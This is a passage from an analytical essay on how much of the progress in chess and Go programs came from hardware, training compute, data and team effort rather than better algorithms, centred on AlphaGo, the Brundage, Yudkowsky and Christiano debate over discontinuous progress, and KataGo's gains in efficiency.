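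Her estimate for Go is also about half, but hardware's share here depends as much on the value of a handicap stone as on *g*. At 100 points per doubling and one doubling every two years, hardware supplies 50 points a year, while programs were improving by one stone a year. Silver and colleagues' conversion puts KGS ranks 230 points apart. If a stone is worth that much, hardware's share is 22%. Baudiš and Gailly measured a stone as worth only about 70 points against Fuego, which makes the share 71%. Programmers also moved to machines with more processors, so *C* may have grown faster than the speed of a typical computer.

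The comparison between algorithms and hardware is cleaner in linear programming, another of Grace's fields, because progress there is measured as speed. Linear programming involves finding the best plan under a set of constraints. For one class of these problems, better algorithms made solvers 3,300 times as fast (11.7 doublings), while better hardware made them 1,600 times as fast (10.6 doublings). But Grace warns that people tend to publish such figures for problems that have improved a lot, so the algorithms' share may be unusually large.

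### The 2008 jump in chess ratings

The jump on the Swedish rating list at the end of 2008 shows how correcting for hardware affects a result that looks early. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports a notable four-year jump in an otherwise regular trend. The list introduced Deep Rybka 3 at the same time as new computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system.

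The average program gained 120 points, and Grace attributes about 30 of these to the operating system, based on another list. The other 90 came from eight times the raw computing power, or three doublings, so each doubling was worth about 30 points. This is well below BELLE's 77, perhaps because these programs were much stronger and because some of the gain from extra cores is lost in coordinating them.

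A program that gains about 250 points in one year has made five years of progress at the earlier pace of 50 points a year, which puts it four years ahead. Without the 120 points from the new computers, the gain is 130 points, or 2.6 years of progress, so the program seems only 1.6 years ahead.

This calculation understates Deep Rybka 3's lead because it removes hardware gains from the new result but leaves them in the trend. If half of the earlier 50 points a year also came from faster computers, software had been adding only 25 points a year. A gain of 130 points is then 5.2 years of software progress, which puts the program 4.2 years ahead. With hardware removed from both, the jump is about as large as it was before any correction. An analyst who adjusts a new record for hardware therefore needs to adjust the older records as well.

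### Swapping programs and machines

A more direct way to separate software from hardware is to run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. With one program and one machine from each era there are four combinations. The ratings below are invented:

| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Old machine | 2,400 | 2,800 |
| New machine | 2,700 | 3,500 |

The total gain is 1,100 points. Changing the machine first adds 300 points, so hardware's share is 27%. Changing the program first adds 400 points and changing the machine then adds the other 700, so hardware's share is 64%. The shares differ because 400 of the points appear only when the new program runs on the new machine, and there is no way to calculate how many of those points are due to each.

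Real programs behave like this because programmers tune them to the computers of the day. Nearly all chess programs from before about 1996 either ran on a single core or used several inefficiently, so they waste most of a modern processor. A modern program may be designed for more memory than an old machine had.

With one thread and about 5,000 simulations per move, the Go program Pachi was 110 points weaker than Fuego. At 20,000 simulations the two were about even, and in Baudiš and Gailly's largest standard test Pachi was three stones stronger. So which program had the better algorithms depends on the hardware used for the comparison. The value of a single feature can also change with the number of simulations. Pachi's preference for moves close to the previous one was worth 66 points at 5,000 simulations and 121 at 250,000.

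In one 2021 test, chess enthusiasts ran Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, on a modern computer to see how far the faster hardware would narrow its gap with Stockfish 13. Rebel had been rated 2,415 on a 90-megahertz Pentium, 1,129 points below Stockfish's rating on newer hardware. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the test could not measure how much Rebel had gained.

Another test avoided this problem by comparing programs closer in age, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. A good desktop processor from 2013 examined about 10 million positions a second, and one from 2021 examined about 78 million. The experimenter imitated the slower machine by shortening the thinking time. Hardware accounted for 30 to 50% of the progress over those eight years, and software for the rest.

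Adding up separate estimates gives hardware a smaller share than the direct test does. Stockfish's developers test each version against earlier ones at equal compute, and have measured a gain of about 700 points over roughly eight years. Three hardware doublings at 70 points each add about 210, or 23% of the combined 910. Games between versions of the same program exaggerate gains, so the direct test is probably more accurate.

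When two programs are too far apart in strength to play a meaningful match, an experimenter can slow the newer one until it scores 50% against the older one. The ratio of their speeds then expresses the software's progress as an amount of compute. This avoids estimating a rating from one-sided games, but the ratio still depends on how fast the older program runs.

### Trading training compute for play-time compute

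All these corrections cover only the computer a program plays on. A program that learns, as AlphaGo did, also uses compute during training, and this training compute can replace compute during play.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how playing strength rises with training compute in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 models with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, saved them at 2,800 points during training and played the saved versions against each other. Between random and perfect play, the best rating rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, or 150 per doubling. The rate was the same on every board size, although each step up in size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

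Jones notes that a player with twice the compute wins roughly two thirds of its games. He gets the same figure from a very simple model in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute, and the highest number wins. The model implies 400 Elo points for a tenfold compute advantage, a little below the 500 he measured, and he says the resemblance may be a coincidence.

Jones then varied how far each model searched during play. On the 9-by-9 board, a model trained with ten times the compute needed only about one-fifteenth of the play-time compute to play equally well, down to a minimum search of a single position. If ten times the training compute adds 500 points, then 15 times the play-time compute does too, which is about 128 points per doubling. This surprised Jones, who had expected the same gain to take much less compute during play than in training. His explanation is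 that a search has to improve only the current move, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

Hex has simple rules, and these boards are small enough for perfect play. But *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

The exchange makes a correction for play-time compute alone unreliable. Take two Hex programs of equal strength, one of which had 100 times the training compute and uses 1/225 of the play-time compute. The play-time correction would raise its rating by about 1,000 points, as if it had much better algorithms, when in fact it only had more training. For a program that learns, the formula therefore needs a second term:

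adjusted rating = observed rating − *g*_play × log₂(*C*/*C*₀) − *g*_train × log₂(*T*/*T*₀)

Here *T* is the program's training compute and *T*₀ the reference amount. In Jones's experiments *g*_play is about 128 and *g*_train about 150, so the second term subtracts the same 1,000 points and the two programs come out equal. The formula is hard to apply to the older Go programs, because many of them had little or no training compute to serve as a reference.

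## AlphaGo compared at equal hardware, data and effort

DeepMind published enough detail about AlphaGo for outsiders to try correcting for hardware. Silver and colleagues' 2016 paper rates the program on 14 hardware configurations, from a single machine with one graphics processor to a cluster with 280. The graphics processors (GPUs), which do the repetitive arithmetic of neural networks quickly, ran AlphaGo's policy and value networks, while ordinary processors (CPUs) played out the simulated games.

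| Program | Search threads | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, one machine | 1 | 48 | 8 | 2,203 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 2 | 48 | 8 | 2,393 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 4 | 48 | 8 | 2,564 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 8 | 48 | 8 | 2,665 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 16 | 48 | 8 | 2,778 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 32 | 48 | 8 | 2,867 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 40 | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
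| AlphaGo, one machine | 40 | 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 40 | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 40 | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo, cluster | 12 | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| AlphaGo, cluster | 24 | 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| AlphaGo, cluster (beat Fan Hui) | 40 | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, cluster (largest tested) | 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |
| Crazy Stone | – | 32 | – | 1,929 |
| Zen | – | 8 | – | 1,888 |

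Secondary accounts often give the largest version's hardware figures for the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. Brundage mentions the cluster "ultimately used" and then gives the largest version's 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. This overstates the hardware by 60% but makes little difference to the strength. The largest version was rated 28 Elo points higher and won 53% of its games against the version that played Fan, with a 95% confidence interval of 39 to 67%.

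The ratings are less exact than they look. The main tournament allowed five seconds a move and the hardware tests allowed two, yet the same ratings of 2,890 and 3,140 appear in both tables. The extra thinking time should have made the programs somewhat stronger. The comparison with human players is also weak, because it rests on ten games between AlphaGo and Fan, of which AlphaGo won eight. Silver and colleagues fixed Fan's rating at 2,908 and did not adjust for the much longer time limits in those games.

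### How much of AlphaGo's strength came from hardware

Brundage starts from the one-GPU version of AlphaGo, which he calls only "slightly higher" than Crazy Stone and Zen. More hardware raised the same program's rating from about 2,200 to over 3,000, the difference between a strong amateur and a professional. He therefore thinks that comparing the cluster version with Crazy Stone means comparing two separate states of the art.

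He is right about the range, but the one-GPU version poorly represents AlphaGo on modest hardware. Even that version led Crazy Stone by 252 points, which implies a score of 81% and is more than one KGS rank. The bigger problem is that most of the gain from extra GPUs came from the second one. Going from one GPU to two added 557 points, from two to four added 112, and from four to eight added 40. Such a large gain from the first doubling looks like a bottleneck, probably because 40 search threads were all waiting for a single chip that had to run both networks. On one machine with 48 CPUs and two GPUs, AlphaGo rated 2,738, which is 809 points above Crazy Stone.

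The cluster added much less strength than its size suggests. The version that beat Fan Hui used 22 times as many GPUs and 25 times as many CPUs as the single-machine version, about four and a half doublings, and was rated 250 Elo points higher. That is around 56 points per doubling. Even this may be an overestimate, because the ratings came from games between versions of one program, which tend to exaggerate gains.

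Those 250 points did matter for the match, because the best single-machine version was rated 18 points below Fan. If that rating was accurate, Fan would have won at least one of the five formal games against it about 98% of the time, and all five about 4% of the time. Brundage similarly guessed that Fan would have won some of the games and perhaps all of them. So although most of AlphaGo's lead over other programs probably didn't depend on the cluster, the clean sweep probably did.

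Brundage also suggests that the size of a jump depends partly on when someone makes the attempt. If someone had first tried these methods 10 or 20 years later, faster hardware might have taken the program from amateur to superhuman level in one leap. On the hardware of 10 or 20 years earlier, the same methods would probably have fallen short. This seems right, and it would help explain why several groups turned to neural networks for Go within a couple of years of one another.

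### Crazy Stone on DeepMind's cluster

Brundage wanted someone to run Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster like AlphaGo's. Nobody is known to have done so, but the gains per doubling measured on older programs allow a rough estimate. The cluster that beat Fan had 37.6 times as many CPUs as Crazy Stone's machine, or 5.2 doublings. Pachi gained about 100 points per doubling in the middle of its range, so a generous estimate is

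adjusted rating = 1,929 + 100 × 5.2 ≈ 2,450

AlphaGo's 3,140 is still 690 points higher, enough to win 98 games in 100.

The real gain would probably have been smaller. Pachi gained only 50 points per doubling at the top of its range, and 40 when the extra processors were spread over a cluster. At those rates, AlphaGo would still lead it by 950 or 1,000 points. The calculation helps Zen more because Zen started with only eight CPUs. After 7.2 doublings its rating would be about 2,610, which is 530 points behind AlphaGo. But Silver and colleagues gave each program the best configuration it supported, so Zen couldn't have used the extra processors unless its programmer had rewritten it.

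This calculation leaves out AlphaGo's 176 GPUs, which Crazy Stone had no way to use. If Crazy Stone could have used them, and each GPU did the work of 100 CPUs, its hardware would have grown by 9.2 doublings. That would have given it a rating of about 2,850, still 290 points below AlphaGo. To close the gap, each GPU would have to replace about 800 CPUs, and the gain would have to stay at 100 points per doubling through 12 doublings. Hardware could therefore explain the whole lead only under assumptions that the measurements on older programs contradict.

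Brundage could find no Go program then in use with more than about 36 CPUs. But Pachi had earlier held a 3 dan rank while running on a cluster with 1,408 threads, more than the number of CPUs AlphaGo used against Fan. Even allowing for older processors and wasted work, this is decent evidence that adding more CPUs would not have brought a conventional program near professional level. AlphaGo's hardware was unusual for its GPUs, which were useful only because AlphaGo had neural networks to run on them.

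The starting gap is uncertain because single-machine AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 even games against other programs, and results that one-sided are a poor measure of the difference in strength. Its handicap games are more informative. It won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone when giving it four stones. That score is worth 210 points and the stones 597, which puts AlphaGo about 810 points ahead, 150 fewer than the ratings do. Subtracting 150 from the estimate of 690 leaves 540.

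At 230 points to a rank, 690 points is three ranks, or three years at the old pace of a stone a year. But that comparison removes the extra hardware from AlphaGo and not from the trend, the same mistake as with the 2008 jump in chess ratings. If faster computers had supplied half of the old pace, as Grace estimated, then better methods had been adding only half a stone a year, and three ranks would be six years of progress from methods alone. With the generous allowance for GPUs, it would be two and a half years. So whether adjusting for hardware makes AlphaGo look less early depends on how much of the earlier progress also came from hardware.

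### The rivals left out of the comparison

DeepMind's tournament did not include the newest programs. Brundage names two: Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen that briefly reached 7 dan, and Facebook's darkforest. The best version of darkforest, darkfmcts3, held a solid 5 dan, two or three ranks better than a few months before, and its developers, Tian and Zhu, listed further improvements they thought were within easy reach. Hassabis said publicly that darkfmcts3 had lost to Zen in the latest KGS tournament, which Tian and Zhu attributed to a glitch.

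Brundage thought that these programs would narrow AlphaGo's lead slightly without eliminating it, and the ratings support this. A program one rank above the Zen in DeepMind's tournament would have an Elo rating of about 2,120, only 60 points below one-GPU AlphaGo but 620 below the two-GPU version and 770 below the full single-machine version.

Brundage thought the best comparison would be with darkfmcts3 on equivalent hardware, but Facebook had taken it offline after AlphaGo's victory. Its largest version used 64 GPUs and eight CPUs, eight times as many GPUs as single-machine AlphaGo and a sixth as many CPUs. Facebook's program ranked 5 dan, one below Crazy Stone, which puts it at perhaps 1,700 on DeepMind's scale, while AlphaGo rated 2,890 with eight GPUs. The conversion is crude, and Brundage doesn't give the hardware behind the 5-dan rank. But a shortage of GPUs can hardly explain why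 Facebook's program was so far behind.

### Data and the size of the team

AlphaGo's policy network learned from 29.4 million positions in 160,000 KGS games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan. Brundage thought this dataset might explain part of the result, but he said he had not looked closely at what other programs trained on. DeepMind's network predicted 57.0% of the experts' moves, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other groups. DeepMind's paper does not show how much of the improvement came from the data and how much from a larger network or better training.

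A network's speed mattered as well as its accuracy. When both chose moves without search, DeepMind's most accurate network won 69% of games against the one AlphaGo used. Inside AlphaGo's search, it won only 5%, because it took 55 milliseconds per evaluation instead of 5. Which network is better depends on how much computing power the program has, so the value of the data can't be cleanly separated from the value of the hardware.

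In adjusting for effort, Brundage considers the developers' expertise as well as their number. David Silver and Aja Huang knew both Go and computer Go well, and Brundage argues that this knowledge guided the choice of networks and training steps. He would have been more impressed if DeepMind had got the same result by applying its existing Atari program to Go. He also notes that people wrote some Go knowledge into the program by hand.

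Silver and colleagues' tests roughly measure how much some of that knowledge helped. When the policy network received only the positions of the stones, AlphaGo won 15% of games against the standard version. When it also received the order of recent moves, which requires little expertise to include, it won 34%. The rest of the standard inputs, such as how close a group is to capture, therefore added about 115 Elo points. This test changed only the policy network. But Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo's simulated games used less hand-written knowledge than those of the best rival programs, so correcting for that difference would probably favour AlphaGo.

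Team size is harder to adjust for. Brundage estimates that 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo, based on a remark by Silver and the number of authors on the paper, and he compares the project to Deep Blue and IBM's Watson. There is no measured gain in Elo per extra researcher, so nobody can subtract the effect of team size from AlphaGo's rating. Brundage's weaker claim, that a forecaster who knew about the team should have expected faster progress than one who looked only at the trend, holds up.

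### The projection for the match with Lee Sedol

Brundage made one numerical prediction. He extended the relationship between GPUs and Elo in DeepMind's hardware tests from two seconds a move to the equivalent of five minutes, which he thought was closer to match conditions. That is 150 times the computation, or 7.2 doublings. The extended line reached an Elo of about 3,500, roughly Lee Sedol's level. He warned that returns might diminish, but he also expected DeepMind to improve the algorithms, so he gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" of winning.

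AlphaGo won 4–1, and the AlphaGo Zero paper rates the winning version at 3,739. I don't think the projection deserves even the credit of being, in Brundage's terms, a naive model that beats no model, although at first sight it looks good and only a little low.

 

The ratings already reflected thinking time. AlphaGo's lead over Fan came from games with an hour for each side, so extending the line from two seconds counts much of that time twice. Five minutes a move was also too generous, since each side in Seoul had two hours, which would run out after 24 moves at that pace. Going from one hour to two is a single doubling. At 56 points per doubling, that raises AlphaGo to about 3,200, some 300 points below Lee, with an expected score of 15% against him.

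By that calculation, more than 500 of the rating points behind the 4–1 result came from changes DeepMind made to the program and its chips between October and March. The Seoul version ran on 48 TPUs, Google's own processors for neural networks, and there is no agreed way to convert those into GPUs. The 3,739 rating also depends on the match itself, because DeepMind used the result against Lee to tie the programs' ratings to human ones.

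### The case that AlphaGo broke the trend

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long argued that AI could advance in sudden leaps, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Brundage's. On the day of the announcement he wrote that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He had misread DeepMind's figure of a decade, which came from expert guesses rather than a trend line, but his main argument doesn't depend on that figure.

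Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page of notes on the dispute, quotes the argument that AlphaGo broke the trend in playing strength with "a very small amount of innovation". Nearly everything in the system already existed, including its standard network components and the hardware for training them. On this argument, a predecessor with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas need not be 95% as good. AlphaGo's predecessors would not form a smooth line on a graph of Go ability, even though someone could always find earlier systems that resembled it.

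DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo with parts removed give this argument real support. All of these versions ran on one machine with 48 CPUs and up to eight GPUs:

| Parts in use | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Search with simulated games, no neural network | 1,457 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with value network | 1,655 |
| Search with value network and simulated games | 2,077 |
| Search with policy and value networks | 2,177 |
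| Search with policy network and simulated games | 2,416 |
| Search with all three | 2,890 |

Without its networks, AlphaGo was rated 472 points below Crazy Stone, so DeepMind had no hidden advantage in conventional Go programming. The networks added 1,433 points, but part of that gain came from hardware, because the version without networks didn't use the GPUs. The value network's contribution is easier to isolate. The full version and the version whose only network was the policy network both used eight GPUs, and the full version was rated 474 points higher, or about two ranks. Other groups already had policy networks, so this difference is the best available measure of what the value network, the paper's newest idea, added at equal hardware.

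The policy network also played well without search, choosing each move after a single pass over the board. A version trained further by playing itself won 85% of games against Pachi, which simulated 100,000 games for every move. The best earlier network of this kind had won 11%, so the gain was about 660 Elo points. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that a general learning method had captured something like the intuition of human players.

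But both sides have overstated this result. Brundage writes that AlphaGo without tree search outperformed every existing system that used it, and the paper's abstract puts the networks level with the state of the art. But Pachi ranked only 2 dan, and the policy network in the table scored 8% against Crazy Stone. That network won all of its very few games against Zen, which is hard to reconcile with its rating. The improved network beat the one in the table more than 80% of the time, which suggests a rating of around 1,760, still below both Crazy Stone and Zen.

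In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky says that he would not have forecast AlphaGo and that he lost money betting against the speed of its gains. He counts this as evidence for sudden progress, because events went further than even he expected. It is also a reason not to treat AlphaGo as a successful prediction of his. Other forecasters were less surprised once they knew about its win over Fan. Just before the match with Lee, participants on the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning.

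After two games of the match, Yudkowsky (2016) suggested in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* that human observers might think a game against a superhuman machine was even until the machine won. Within days, he added a note that AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game had at least partly invalidated this.

### Christiano's replies

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects fairly smooth progress, debated the case with Yudkowsky in 2021. His main reply was that hardly anyone had invested in Go. When only one or two programmers work on a field at a time, they leave easy improvements that a large company can make quickly. He expects far fewer jumps in fields where many firms already spend heavily, so he thinks AlphaGo is weak evidence about those fields.

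He also disputed the size of the jump. He estimated that the best programs of 2012 were amateur 4 or 5 dan, and that the AlphaGo that beat Fan about four years later was four or five stones stronger, with one of those stones coming from more computation during play. That is roughly on schedule if the trend was a stone a year. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the unit in hindsight because they made the record look smooth, and he asked what the graph would look like in Elo. Christiano answered that the estimate of a stone a year was older than AlphaGo, and that by a stone he meant a fixed number of Elo points anyway.

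But Christiano then worked through the later versions and raised his estimate from five or six years ahead of trend to "probably 10". AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, rated about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At an earlier pace of 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, which put it 11 years ahead. He took off at least two years for hardware and something for ratings inflated by games between related programs. So the two men were closer on Go than the tone of their debate suggests. They agreed that DeepMind's programs ended up far above the old trend, but disagreed about whether other kinds of AI would behave the same way.

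The investment argument is plausible but hard to test on Go. Christiano would like to plot Elo against research spending, but nobody has the spending figures for earlier programs. Darkfmcts3 doesn't fit his argument well, because one or two people improved it by two or three ranks in a few months. Low investment may explain why that improvement was still possible in 2015, but the size of DeepMind's team can't explain why it came so fast.

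Yudkowsky's evidence also has a gap, because the public saw AlphaGo only when it was finished. Issawiki asks whether there was also a jump inside DeepMind, and how good the second-best design was. The versions with parts removed fill in several steps between ratings of 1,457 and 2,890, but DeepMind made them by taking the finished program apart, so they don't record its development. One earlier step that is public is the network that won 11% of its games against Pachi, built by four people who later co-wrote the AlphaGo paper. A dated list of internal ratings from 2014 and 2015 would answer both questions, but DeepMind has not published one.

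### What later programs add

In 2017 AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0, using four TPUs on one machine against its opponent's 48. That score implies, with 95% confidence, a lead of at least 600 Elo points, and correcting for hardware would make the lead larger. AlphaGo Zero's network alone, without any search, had an Elo rating of 3,055, within 100 points of the version that ran on 176 GPUs when it beat Fan two years earlier.

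So the need for the cluster was temporary. This doesn't prove that the methods of October 2015 were far ahead, since DeepMind had two more years to improve them and AlphaGo Zero took a great deal of computation to train. But AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, which weakens the argument about data. Brundage had written before the match with Lee that success through self-play alone, or in other games, should raise people's opinion of the techniques. Both had happened by the end of 2017, when AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi.

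Zen is a better test of whether strong play required DeepMind's resources. In November 2016, a version that used neural networks and ran on one machine with ordinary graphics cards played three even games against the 9-dan Cho Chikun and won one. In March 2017, Zen beat another 9-dan, Iyama Yuta, though it lost to two others at the same event.

Zen, a much smaller project running on a single machine, won an even game against a 9-dan eight months after AlphaGo did. Its opponent, Cho, was 60 and past his peak. Zen's developers had also read DeepMind's paper and would presumably have taken longer without it, so eight months is probably a minimum for how far DeepMind brought the date forward.

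## Adjusting for training compute and spending

AlphaGo Zero needed only four TPUs to play, but it became strong by first playing against itself on far more hardware. Correcting only for the compute used during play would therefore make it look like a program that used little compute. Jones's Hex experiments showed that for a system that learns, we need to correct for training compute too.

Adjusting for training compute is harder than adjusting for play-time compute. An experimenter can measure the effect of play-time compute by halving a program's thinking time, but measuring the effect of training compute requires training the program again. The companies with the largest training runs also tend not to publish the figures.

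### Effective compute

Researchers usually measure training compute in floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a computer performs while training a model. These counts are hard to compare across years because methods improve. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. If this year's methods need a third of the operations that last year's needed to reach the same ability, 10²⁵ operations this year are equivalent to 3 × 10²⁵ last year.

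Physical compute depends on how much money a developer spends and how much computing the money buys, so effective compute has three factors:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose that in one year spending on the largest training run triples, chips deliver 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and efficiency triples. Effective compute then grows 12.6-fold (3 × 1.4 × 3). On a logarithmic scale, spending and efficiency each supply 43% of that growth and chips 13%. The example is invented, but the real figures are similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives growth of about 5 times a year in physical compute for the largest models and 2 to 6 times a year in efficiency, or 10 to 30 times combined.

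Spending differs from the other two factors because a company can raise it overnight. If a developer spends several times the going amount on one system, the result will look early by

years = ln(budget multiple) / ln(usual yearly growth in effective compute)

With usual growth of 12.6 times a year, a tenfold budget looks like 0.9 years of progress, but in a slower field it looks like much more. If hardware doubles every two years and algorithms contribute as much as hardware, roughly as Grace estimated for Go, effective compute doubles every year. A tenfold budget then looks like 3.3 years of progress and a hundredfold budget like 6.6, even with no new ideas. If the next system returns to an ordinary budget, it won't set a record, and progress will seem to stall until the usual growth catches up.

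### AlphaGo Zero and the 2018 trend

The best-known trend in training compute comes from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), usually called "AI and Compute". OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet had five years before. Doubling every two years would have given only a sevenfold increase. OpenAI attributed the growth partly to specialized chips, but mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

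The same analysis estimates that training AlexNet took about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. AlphaGo Zero therefore took about 1,700 petaflop/s-days, or 1.5 × 10²³ operations. OpenAI aimed for accuracy only to within a factor of two or three. A commenter on the online post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* calculated that AlphaStar, DeepMind's later StarCraft program, took 2 × 10²³ operations, and considered that about the same as AlphaGo Zero.

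A trend line fitted through AlphaGo Zero can't show whether AlphaGo Zero was early, so the fit has to exclude it. The next-largest run in OpenAI's worked examples is a neural translation system from 2016, at 79 petaflop/s-days. From AlexNet to that system, compute doubled every 3.5 months. Extending the line by 13 months, to October 2017, gives about 1,000 petaflop/s-days, which puts AlphaGo Zero two or three months ahead of the trend. That small lead means little, because OpenAI's figure for the translation system includes a rough factor of 32 to allow for its larger dataset.

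Measured against a longer record, however, AlphaGo Zero's training compute was about three and a half years ahead of trend. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a 300,000-fold increase would take 8.6 years, but the increase leading to AlphaGo Zero took about five.

Growth has also been slower since. The highest estimate in the database is 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. That is about 6,000 times AlphaGo Zero's compute nine years earlier, or growth of 2.7 times a year. If tenfold growth had continued, the largest run would now be more than 100,000 times the size of GPT-6 Astra's. Two months after OpenAI published its series, Carey (2018) questioned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* whether such growth could last. The largest runs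 used hardware that cost only a few million dollars, so companies could still spend much more, but they could not keep multiplying their budgets at that pace. AlphaGo Zero was also an unusually large run near the end of OpenAI's series, which makes the slope too steep.

### KataGo and the falling cost of strong play

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) showed how much a better method could reduce this compute. David Wu's program KataGo learns entirely from its own games, as AlphaZero does. DeepMind's main AlphaZero run for Go used 5,000 TPUs for a total of about 41 TPU-years. Facebook's reimplementation, ELF OpenGo, took about 74 GPU-years. KataGo overtook ELF after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type as ELF's, or 1.4 GPU-years. It won 60 to 64% of the games in each of three 400-game matches against ELF.

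Wu's headline figure, a 50-fold reduction in compute, is relative to ELF. Nobody has measured the reduction relative to AlphaGo Zero, and TPU-years don't convert neatly into GPU-years. The 50-fold figure is also rough, because Wu estimated the compute used for each position from the size of the network. Leela Zero, a volunteer project that ran for years, used at least ten times as much compute as KataGo.

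To find out where the saving came from, Wu trained versions of KataGo for two days with one technique removed each time:

| Technique removed | Elo points lost | Extra training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deep search on only some moves | 87 | 1.37× |
| Forced exploration, with bad moves then removed from the training data | 53 | 1.25× |
| Network layers that summarize the whole board | 176 | 1.60× |
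| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30× |
| Predicting the score and who will own each point | 190 | 1.65× |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 161 | 1.55× |

KataGo searched deeply on a quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest. This helps because the program learns to judge positions from the results of whole games, so it needs many games, and these can be played with quick searches. It learns to choose moves from deep searches, which are slow. Predicting the owner of each point also helps, because a wrong prediction about one corner locates the network's error on the board, whereas the result of a lost game doesn't identify which mistake lost it.

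The product of the six factors is 9.1. The last two are specific to Go and account for a factor of 2.6, leaving a factor of 3.6 for general methods. Wu thinks 9.1 is too low because several techniques were still becoming more valuable when the two-day runs ended, but he attributes part of the remaining gap to differences in engineering.

KataGo is an example of methods improving more than results. Its lead over ELF was under 100 Elo points, which would barely show in a record series. The table implies that doubling the training time was worth between 165 and 265 points at that stage, compared with the 150 that Jones measured in Hex. A 50-fold reduction in compute is 5.6 halvings, so even at Jones's lower rate, KataGo's methods were worth about 850 points at equal compute.

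The same rates allow a rough correction to Christiano's estimate that AlphaGo Zero was 11 years ahead of the old trend, before allowing for hardware. AlphaGo Zero used about 180 times the training compute implied by the long-run trend, a difference of 7.5 doublings. At 150 points per doubling, the extra compute was worth about 1,100 points, or 5.6 years of progress at the earlier pace of 200 points a year. At 200 points per doubling, it was worth 7.5 years. That leaves AlphaGo Zero three and a half to five and a half years ahead, compared with Christiano's final estimate of about ten years for DeepMind's programs generally. The calculation uses a compute trend from other kinds of AI, because older Go programs did little training. It also assumes that each doubling adds as many points at much higher levels of play. If returns diminish, the correction is too large.

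ELF used roughly the methods of 2017, so KataGo's 50-fold reduction in compute relative to ELF by 2019 suggests that someone with KataGo's compute budget had to wait about two years for the methods to become efficient enough. On that view, DeepMind's spending brought self-play at this level forward by about two years. But Wu started from AlphaZero's published design, and without it the wait would have been longer. KataGo also kept the core of that design, which counts in favour of DeepMind's original ideas, which needed so much compute at first because nobody had yet refined them.

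More efficient training reduced compute use only briefly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts KataGo's third major run at 6,730 GPU-days, about 18 GPU-years, and its latest network at at least 15,881 GPU-days, about 44 GPU-years. The latest network therefore used around 30 times the compute of the 19-day run and more than half of what ELF used. A graph of KataGo's strength over time reflects both better methods and much more compute.

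### Estimating algorithmic efficiency

KataGo is unusual in having a close predecessor to compare with. The earliest well-known estimate for AI in general came in 2020, when Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained a series of published image-recognition models, stopping each one once it matched AlexNet's 2012 score. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, which works out to a factor of 1.7 a year.

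Retraining is expensive, so later researchers fitted curves to results that others had already published. In simplified form, the curve is

error = *E* + *A* / (*C*e^(*gt*))^*a*

where *C* is training compute, *t* is the date and *E* is the error that no amount of compute removes. *A* sets the size of the remaining error and *a* how quickly it falls. The term *C*e^(*gt*) is effective compute, and *g* is the rate at which efficiency grows. The fit looks for the values that best match the recorded errors of many models.

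Epoch AI's researchers applied this approach to image recognition in 2022 and to language models in 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects the results. The compute needed for a given score on the ImageNet test halved every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. For 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the halving time was 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3.

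Over seven years, halving every 9 months gives a factor of about 650, and the interval of 4 to 25 months gives factors from two million down to 10. Hernandez and Brown's 44 is well below 650 but within that range. The range is so wide because an uncertainty that looks tolerable for one year compounds over seven.

The newest estimates are mostly higher, and no more precise. Epoch AI lists several, including one by Aaron Scher and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, both from 2025:

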